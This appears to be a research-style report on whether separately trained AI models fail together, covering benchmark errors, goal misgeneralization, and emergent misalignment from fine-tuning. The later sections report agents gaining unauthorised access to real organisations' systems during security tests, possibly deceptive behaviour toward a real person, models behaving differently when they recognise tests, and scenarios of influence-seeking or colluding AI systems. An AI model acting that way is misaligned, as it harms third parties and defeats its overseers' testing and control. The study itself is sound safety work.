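Overlapping training text is the most popular explanation for shared errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models repeat factual errors from their training data, so two models trained on the same mistaken page could make the same error. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) asked models to write wrong options for exam questions. Different models wrote similar options, generally unlike those people had written, and the Qwen models, which probably share training data, were the most alike. A benchmark that uses wrong options written by a language model might therefore build a shared error into the test. This evidence is circumstantial, because most companies keep their training data secret. The strongest support comes from image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues found that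 two networks' errors differed more when the networks were trained on different pictures than when they had different designs.

Some models may learn directly from another model's outputs. That could explain the similarity between a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so could one company licensing the other's model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this problem, but that does not rule out copying between companies. Neither study shows how much of the average similarity comes from copying.

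Goel and colleagues compared *base* models, which have only learned to continue text, with *instruction-tuned* models, which have had further training to follow requests. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. They also examined Falcon Mamba, which processes text through a running summary instead of the attention mechanism that transformers use. The table shows CAPA for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

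| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama / Mistral | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama / Mistral | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and tuning. Similarity was higher among tuned models than base models, which supports the claim about tuning. The claim about architecture is harder to accept, since similarity to Llama fell from 0.17 to 0.07 when the tuned Falcon transformer was replaced with Mamba. But Mamba could have had a lower CAPA score because it was less confident, without making different mistakes, and one family of models is too little evidence to decide.

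### Harder, reworded and different questions

Anyone who picks two models because they made different mistakes on a benchmark needs them to keep making different mistakes on other data. Chen tested 15 models from nine providers on both an easier mix of four benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| | Easier mix | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best model | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Error correlation, same provider | 0.528 | 0.402 |
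| Error correlation, different providers | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Questions that all 15 got wrong | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The correlation fell on the harder questions, but two models can still be wrong together more often there, which makes one a less reliable backup for the other. For example, if two models from different providers are 85% accurate on the mix and 75% accurate on MMLU-Pro, the measured correlations imply that both are wrong on 8.1% of the mix and 13.4% of MMLU-Pro. The advantage of choosing a different provider also shrank, from 0.069 to 0.022. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in subject as well as difficulty and have only 480 and 200 questions.

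Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models got them right and found about the same average CAPA at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest. But across their 15 training tasks, CAPA depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. CAPA measured on one task would therefore be a poor guide to CAPA on another. Because pairs differ so little within a task, their ranking there is also likely to be mostly noise. All 12 pairs combined a small model with a larger one, though, so a more varied set of pairs might give a clearer ranking.

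Rewording a prompt does not expose every error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed the work of 53 people in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each graduate-level science question, with four options, 50 times. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave mostly the same answer and was nearly always wrong for every person who asked, although usually only two or three people asked the same question. In a smaller check, two of Anthropic's Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance, but a third, larger Claude model did not clearly do so. Shuffling the options showed that part of the models' consistency came from the position of an answer, as in Ali's experiment.

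None of these studies ranks pairs of models by similarity on one set of questions and checks the ranking on another, and no other published study appears to have done so. Two papers report the closest results. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.88), but two models can keep the same accuracy ranks while their errors become more or less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that GPT-4o and Claude remained the most similar pair after questions whose answers might have leaked into training were removed, but it compared only three pairs, and the remaining questions were part of the original set.

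A proper test would have four steps:

1. Choose models of similar accuracy from many developers and leave out near-copies. A pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra would top the list on any test and make the ranking look more stable than it is.
2. Split the familiar questions in half at random. Rank the pairs on each half by shared error rate, kappa and the rate of matching wrong answers, and compare the two rankings to see how much noise alone changes the order.
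3. Rank the same pairs on harder questions, on questions written after the models' training ended, and on reworded questions with shuffled options, after people have checked all the answer keys.
4. Compare the old and new rankings, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. Forty models make 780 pairs, but each model appears in 39 of them, so the pairs are far from 780 separate pieces of evidence.

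If the two halves of the familiar questions had a rank correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.4 with either half, most of the loss would be due to the shift. If the two halves correlated at only 0.4, the benchmark would be too noisy for choosing a pair of models, even for familiar questions. Goel and colleagues already have answers from the same 130 models to both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, so a first version of this test would need no new answers.

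## Agents that learn the wrong goal: whether separate training runs choose the same one

The language models in the previous section gave wrong answers to separate questions. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, so it can also fail by skilfully pursuing a goal its designers didn't want. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward when it does well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward doesn't favour either one.

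*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, and the goal pursued instead is a *proxy goal*. Anyone who trains several agents so that one can catch another's mistakes needs to know whether they would all learn the same proxy goal.

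### A coin that was always in the same place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The layout changed from level to level, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

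Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and doing it in more levels helped further. In the 2% case, an agent that ignored the coin would still have earned about 98% of the possible reward, so a small difference in reward between the two goals was enough to change what the agents learned. Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

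A few exceptions in the training data don't always stop a model from learning the wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large. The 100 copies of BERT also learned the word-overlap shortcut despite the exceptions in their training data.

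The CoinRun agent had two parts that learned together, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So both parts had missed the intended goal, apparently in the same way. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. Two systems can therefore appear to share a proxy goal under one shift and turn out to have different ones under another.

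### A thousand agents in a small maze

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this test was flawed because the agent received a shrunken picture of the maze, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

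They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. This cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiments, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, with only the seed changing between runs, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. Using an invisible object, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this happened about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. The results depended on which objects they offered the agents.

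| Choice offered after training on a yellow line | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Red line or green line, on a black background | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive pictures, as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can't detect a green line on a black background, and one that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line. Both find the yellow line equally well, so training doesn't favour either channel.

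The explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's choice between the red and green lines should almost determine its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, but the first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected them all to behave alike. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

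They then trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and looked for unusual behaviour. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when the lines had only one colour channel.

### Telling a shared bias from a chance choice

The CoinRun agents all made the same mistake, whereas the choice between red and green lines varied between runs. Both are cases of underspecification, but the training method favoured one goal more strongly in CoinRun. "Move right" was apparently much easier to learn than "find the coin", while the red and green channels were about equally useful.

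Agents with either goal succeed on the training levels, so results there can't distinguish the two cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later study using similar mazes, found that agents scored highly on levels where the proxy and intended goals coincide, regardless of the training method and mix of levels.

Suppose each run learns either the intended goal or one proxy, and always acts on it. The table shows what two runs from the same method would do when the goals require different actions, depending on what share of runs learn the proxy.

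| Share of runs that learn the proxy | Agreement in training | Average agreement after the shift | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 in 512 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.0004% | 0.2% |

In the middle row, each pair of agents either always agrees or never does, and the 50% is an average over pairs. A few levels of the right kind would therefore show whether a given pair had learned the same goal, but it is hard to know which levels to build. The agents looked nearly uniform when tested with the red line and yellow gem, but they split when tested with the green line.

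Showing that a bias is shared also takes many runs. If ten runs all learn the same proxy, up to about a quarter of all possible runs could still learn something else, at 95% confidence. Having a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 512 would require training about 1,500 agents. The agreement between seeds that Langosco and colleagues found is good evidence of a strong bias in CoinRun, but it can't rule out rare exceptions.

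### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that something similar can happen when developers fine-tune a language model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as teaching material for a security course.

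How often the answers are misaligned depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often it happens in other models. They trained 12 open models separately on insecure code and secure code, with two seeds for each. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the version trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code.

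| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

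GPT-4o also showed the effect, with a gap of 2.38 points. So the same training recipe produced broad misbehaviour in some models but not others, and the effect was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters.

Three models showed a significant effect with only one of the two seeds, which suggests that chance plays a part. Measurement noise could also explain the difference. The gap was larger with the second seed for all five models. If the seeds affected each model independently, all five gaps would change in the same direction only one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence that the seed may have set something the runs had in common, such as the order of the training examples, but two seeds are too few to tell.

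The content of the training data mattered more than the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the same sentences, compared with 28% of the runs on insecure code. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since bad medical advice is closer than insecure code to questions about harm.

Two models that misbehave equally often may misbehave in different ways, just as two classifiers with equal accuracy can make different errors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in which behaviours had increased. However, the researchers trained each combination of model and data set only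 once, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed.

### Do the runs change in the same way internally?

Separate runs that learn the same wrong lesson may also change in the same way internally. A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others studied models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average representations during misaligned and aligned answers, which is a direction in that space. The *cosine similarity* between these directions was mostly above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions.

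Such comparisons only make sense between fine-tuned versions of one starting model, because the numbers in separately pretrained models have no common meaning. The result is therefore direct evidence only about whether copies of one model converge, not about whether models from different companies do.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with training data in the form of advice, chat or code. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content.

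| Starting model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

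The directions matched when the data had a similar format and mostly didn't otherwise. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a direction from a model's representations. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. A safeguard built from one misaligned copy could therefore make another copy of the same model more misaligned.

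Nadaf found more convergence in a narrower test. Three versions of one Qwen model, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 expected by chance. Nadaf also found that, before any harmful training, the original model had a small set of directions that separates a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking random directions during fine-tuning had no effect, while blocking this set reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But blocking this set also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical remedy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly reports that narrow training in many domains activates internal features for a "misaligned persona".

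This suggests that the copies converge because pretraining has already made one kind of broad change easy, and different sorts of bad advice all push the model towards it, much as the CoinRun levels made "move right" easy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a different outcome by training one model on the same financial advice with several learning schedules. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better behaved and had learned the task equally well.

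Copies with similar internal directions may still fail on different questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), versions trained on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on the same 168 prompts. If their failures were independent, the medical and financial versions would both fail about 9% of the time, and the most they could both fail is 26.8%. The three rates alone don't show how often both actually failed.

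Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the failures follow a pattern. In 12 combinations of model and data, they measured how far each question lay from the training data in the original model's representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to nearer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Two copies trained on similar data would therefore tend to fail on many of the same questions, and a developer could partly predict which ones before training. But small changes can disrupt the pattern. Rewriting the training data in another format cut misalignment by about half on average, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

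### Unsanctioned actions during tests in 2026

In 2026, several developers and testers reported AI agents acting against real targets during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. All three incidents involved a third party's test environment that was supposed to contain only fictional targets. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

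Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July. In 10 of 122 test runs with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. AISI said that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

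AISI's tests are better evidence on whether different models go wrong together, because seven models faced the same kind of challenge. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with out-of-bounds actions were Mythos 5's. If each model had about 17 of the 122 runs, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. The other five models had no recorded cases, but a model that did this 16% of the time could still have produced none in 17 runs. The models therefore seem to differ considerably in how readily they act out of bounds, but the tests can't rule out this behavior in any of them.

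Counting incidents across companies is less informative. Anthropic found three cases in a review of 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, while AISI found incidents in about one run in 12. These rates aren't comparable, because most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the agent no opportunity to reach a real system. The known cases also come only from organisations that searched their records and published what they found. Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from a second independent tester on the day AISI published its own. A company with no published incidents may have safer models or better-isolated tests, or it may not have reviewed its runs.

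The shared setup is another reason for caution, because if several models go wrong in the same faulty environment, the fault may explain much of the similarity, just as a hard input makes separately written programs fail together. It is also unclear whether these are cases of goal misgeneralization, since an agent that believes every target is fictional may be pursuing the goal its testers gave it. In a technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Still, AISI described the most serious Mythos 5 case as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

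In CoinRun, researchers could answer such questions by moving the coin and training more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that retraining frontier models many times with different seeds would be infeasible. Mythos 5's 17 actions all come from one trained model, so we can't tell from them whether repeating the training with another seed would have produced the same behavior.

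## Whether ordinary benchmark shifts tell us about new, high-stakes situations

Researchers cannot test models on an emergency that has never happened, so anyone who wants two models to check each other in such a situation has to reason from shifts already studied. The natural argument is that agreement between models changed predictably on tens of published shifts, so it will change predictably on the next one.

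Using benchmark results to predict how a method will do in a new situation relies on a *reference class*, a group of past cases that supposedly resemble the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that people often make this argument without stating it. Someone who trusts a method because it did well in experiments is assuming that whatever made it work there will also hold in the new situation.

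### The case for the inference

The published shifts are quite varied. Baek and colleagues alone used more than 20 benchmarks, from remade test sets to product reviews, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the same pattern in some fine-tuned language models. A user can also check the trend on unlabelled data before relying on it, and on the tissue slides and wildlife cameras the poor fit would have been a warning.

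If 20 published shifts all followed the pattern and the next shift is a random draw from the same source, up to 14% of such shifts could still break it, at 95% confidence. Many published shifts are variations on CIFAR-10, and if the 20 amount to only eight separate cases, the limit rises to 31%. Known exceptions include Lee and colleagues' simple models, whose disagreement followed a line while their errors did not.

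Results on ordinary benchmark shifts are useful evidence for a company about to use its models in one more hospital or city. High-stakes situations aren't always unusual, and a decision about an ordinary-looking scan can matter a great deal. The evidence is much weaker when the next shift comes from a different source than the benchmark shifts.

### Researchers choose shifts they can label

A benchmark needs correct answers, so its designers choose inputs that someone can recognise and label. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists whether a shift is solvable at all as one of the questions designers face. It also notes that most image benchmarks contain only one kind of shift, such as new backgrounds or a new artistic style.

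An emergency may change many things at once. Suppose fog alone lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 87%, and an unfamiliar camera angle alone does the same. If the two drops add up on the probit scale, accuracy with both is about 73%. But benchmarks that change one thing at a time can't show whether the drops add up, or whether two models would still fail on different pictures with both changes present. In some emergencies, even experts may not agree on the right answer.

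Some benchmarks, such as the tissue slides and wildlife pictures, do sample real changes that nobody designed to be tidy. Including them makes the reference class more representative but the pattern less reliable. The tissue slides and wildlife pictures are two of the shifts on which the lines fitted worst, and Salaudeen and colleagues found large groups of inputs with a falling line inside benchmarks whose overall line rises.

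### No method works for every shift

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. They say that their own threshold-confidence method, which Baek and colleagues compared with ALine, must also fail on some shifts. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the familiar data and unlimited unlabelled new data could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift left one possible relation between inputs and labels.

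The cough example from the discussion of label shift shows why. In the first clinic, half the patients are sick, and 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people cough. Two models both call a patient sick if the patient coughs, and both are 85% accurate. In a second clinic, only 13.5% of patients cough. That figure fits two explanations:

| | Fewer people are sick (label shift) | Fewer people cough, but a cough means the same (covariate shift) |
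|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who cough | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Agreement between the models | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of each model | 89.5% | 82.8% |
| Shared error rate | 10.5% | 17.2% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those data can tell the cases apart. Agreement stays at 100% in both, while accuracy rises in one and falls in the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning without labels for the new data can fail even under the common assumption that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Success also depends on whether the new inputs resemble the old ones and whether a single rule works well on both. The paper gives two tasks that look the same from the available data. A standard correction, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new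 inputs, greatly helps in one and does great harm in the other.

Guarding against every possibility also makes predictions less specific. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* studies methods that return a list of possible labels instead of one answer. If two possible situations have the same unlabelled inputs, a method that is safe in the worse one must include labels that are unnecessary in the better one. A doctor using such a method would get longer lists of possible diagnoses even when the shift was harmless.

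Rosenfeld and Garg reply that real shifts are not the worst imaginable, because the right answers aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier. If they were, accuracy after a shift would be exactly 0%, which hardly ever happens. They think the true rule is more likely to be fairly simple and to fit the familiar data. That assumption is reasonable when the shift is to a new hospital. The impossibility results show that past success can't rule out a bad shift, not that the next one will be bad.

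### The first event provides no sample

Checking an agreement line requires a sample of the new inputs. If two models agree on 80% of inputs after a shift, an engineer could estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points from 1,000 inputs, but only to within about 25 points from ten. The first case of a new disease or the first hour of a new kind of cyberattack may provide fewer than ten inputs.

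Yu and colleagues sort ways of evaluating models by whether labelled, unlabelled or no test data are available. With no test data, researchers can only study properties of the model or its training data, such as how stable the model's answers are under small changes. Yu and colleagues describe this as the hardest of the three approaches, and say that lacking test data is common because shifts in open settings are usually unknown beforehand.

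Some dangerous situations develop slowly enough to provide a sample, though, and engineers can simulate others. A power company can run its models on records of past storms or on simulated ones. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of, so it can't test models on the surprises that make a first event dangerous.

### An attacker chooses the inputs

Miller and colleagues' proof of the accuracy line doesn't cover shifts that an attacker chooses to make the models fail. If two models are both wrong on the same 1% of ordinary inputs, someone who can try inputs on copies of both has a 95% chance of finding a shared failure within 300 random tries. The attacker can then use that input repeatedly, so the rate of shared failures can rise well above 1%. If both models give the same wrong answer, checking whether they agree won't reveal the error.

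The measurement is of some use against attackers. If the shared error rate were 1 in 10,000, random search would take about 30,000 tries, and a lower rate would require more. Keeping one model private also helps. But an attacker who knows how the models work can search much more efficiently than at random, and benchmark shifts give little idea of how efficiently.

### A model may recognise the test

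An image classifier can't tell that a picture comes from a benchmark in any sense that matters here, but a language model acting as an agent might notice that a situation looks artificial and behave differently. If two agents both act safely whenever they recognise a test, they will agree perfectly on those tests whatever they would do elsewhere, so we could learn nothing about real use from that agreement. In the 2026 security incidents, Claude models reacted differently from one another to signs that their targets were real.

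A developer can also measure agreement on records of real use, where there is no test for a model to recognise. This works well for everyday behaviour, but it doesn't help with rare opportunities to do harm, which may not appear in the records at all. If the developer stages such an opportunity, it becomes the kind of test that an agent is most likely to find suspicious.

### Dependence in the extremes

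Financial risk managers have a related problem, because they want to know whether investments that move fairly independently on ordinary days will fall together in a crash. A correlation doesn't answer this. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, describe *tail dependence* as the amount of dependence in the extreme corner of two variables' joint distribution. For two quantities X and Y, the usual measure for bad outcomes is

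tail dependence = the limit, as q shrinks to 0, of P(Y is among its worst fraction q, given that X is among its worst fraction q).

If the limit is 0, then when one quantity is extreme enough, the other is almost never equally extreme. If the limit is 0.25, the other is equally extreme about a quarter of the time, however extreme the first is.

Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn against assuming that what holds for normal and similar distributions holds in general. Two jointly normal quantities with a correlation below 1 have no tail dependence, but a pair with heavier tails, in which extreme values are more common, can have strong tail dependence at the same correlation. The table compares two pairs with a correlation of 0.5, one normal and one following a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard model for heavy-tailed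 data.

| If one quantity is among its worst... | Chance that the other is too, normal pair | Heavier-tailed pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Suppose each quantity is a score for how badly a model does on an input. In a test with 1,000 ordinary inputs, each model has 50 inputs in its worst 5%. The two models would share about 12 of these in the normal case and 17 in the heavier-tailed one, a difference small enough to be chance. The two cases differ fivefold among the worst 0.1%, but each model has only one input there. So the test can't show which case applies to the worst inputs, where it matters most.

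Tail dependence describes rare values from a single, unchanging distribution, but a shift can bring kinds of input that distribution never contained. Tail dependence is therefore a fair model of an emergency that is an extreme version of ordinary conditions, such as a very severe storm, but not of something entirely new. It is also an incomplete measure of danger. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* shows that, under the measure of risk in the European Union's insurance rules, positive tail dependence doesn't always mean a smaller benefit from combining two risks.

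Stock markets provide a real example. Longin and Solnik (2001), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, studied monthly returns in the five largest markets from 1959 to 1996. Looking only at months when one market moved a lot can raise its measured correlation with another, even if the relation between them never changed. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and the first market's variance in the selected months is four times the usual, the measured correlation will be about 0.76. Longin and Solnik therefore worked out what correlation to expect among large returns if the markets followed a normal distribution with a constant correlation, and compared this with the correlation in the data.

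Longin and Solnik found that large gains fitted the expectation, but large losses were much more strongly correlated than it predicted. Correlation depended on whether markets were falling, not on how volatile they were. Measuring it in calm or rising markets would therefore have underestimated how strongly markets are correlated when they fall. Nobody knows whether AI models behave similarly, but the result shows that the direction of a change can matter as well as its size.

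### Failing together in a crisis

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that depends on many automated systems. Some of them have learned to seek influence, and they behave well because being useful is the best way to get it. Eventually society could no longer recover from many systems failing at once, which he calls a *correlated automation failure*. At that point, the influence-seeking systems lose their incentive to behave well.

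Christiano expects the failure to begin during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few systems to go wrong, which makes the disturbance larger. That pushes other systems further from the conditions they trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. He also worries that fixing small failures quickly could leave society without any medium-sized ones as a warning.

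The shifted data in a benchmark stay the same whatever the models do, but in the crisis Christiano describes, each failure changes the inputs to other systems, so the shift grows as more systems fail. Two systems could fail nearly independently on any fixed data set and still fail one after the other when each failure affects the next system's inputs. His scenario doesn't establish how likely such a cascade is, though.

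Eric Drexler's *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) considers a different danger, that several very capable AI systems will cooperate against people and so amount to a single system. Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions designers can control, so it isn't inevitable, although many researchers assume it is. Collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, when they can't communicate freely, and when a system gains by exposing the others. People could then use some systems to propose plans and others to criticise them, without fully trusting any of them.

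Drexler's argument about systems that act together on purpose is fairly convincing, since designers can restrict communication and choose rewards before any crisis. But it doesn't settle whether diverse systems make the same mistakes by accident. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes wouldn't need to plan together either, because one crisis could change all their incentives. Diversity would help if the systems reacted differently to the crisis, but measurements on ordinary inputs may not show whether they would.

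### Searching for the worst disagreement

Some methods don't assume that the old trend will continue. Rosenfeld and Garg's method looks at the new inputs and asks how wrong a model could be if the right answers followed some other simple rule. They train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is

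disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data.

If the critic were the true rule, these disagreements would be the model's errors. The true rule is unknown, but as long as its discrepancy is no larger than the critic's,

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + discrepancy + allowance for sampling.

Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on familiar pictures, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of those and 31% of the new ones, a discrepancy of 30 points. With 5,000 pictures of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 5 points, so the error rate on the new pictures should be at most about 40%. With only 68 new pictures, as in their smallest test, the allowance would be 19 points and the limit 54%.

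The limit on a model's error rate also limits how often two models are both wrong, because they can't both be wrong more often than either one is. If the limits for two models are 40% and 25%, both are wrong at most 25% of the time. This holds even if their errors aren't independent, but the limit may be much higher than the real rate.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 groups of image datasets. The table gives some of their results, leaving out networks trained to make familiar and new inputs look alike. The critic used either the network's internal representation or the network's scores for each class.

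| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | How often the true error was no higher than the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Threshold confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using the internal representation | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% |

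The confidence methods' estimates were closer on average but usually too optimistic, and more so when the shift did more damage. The critic's estimates were less precise but safer. Rosenfeld and Garg didn't include ALine in this comparison.

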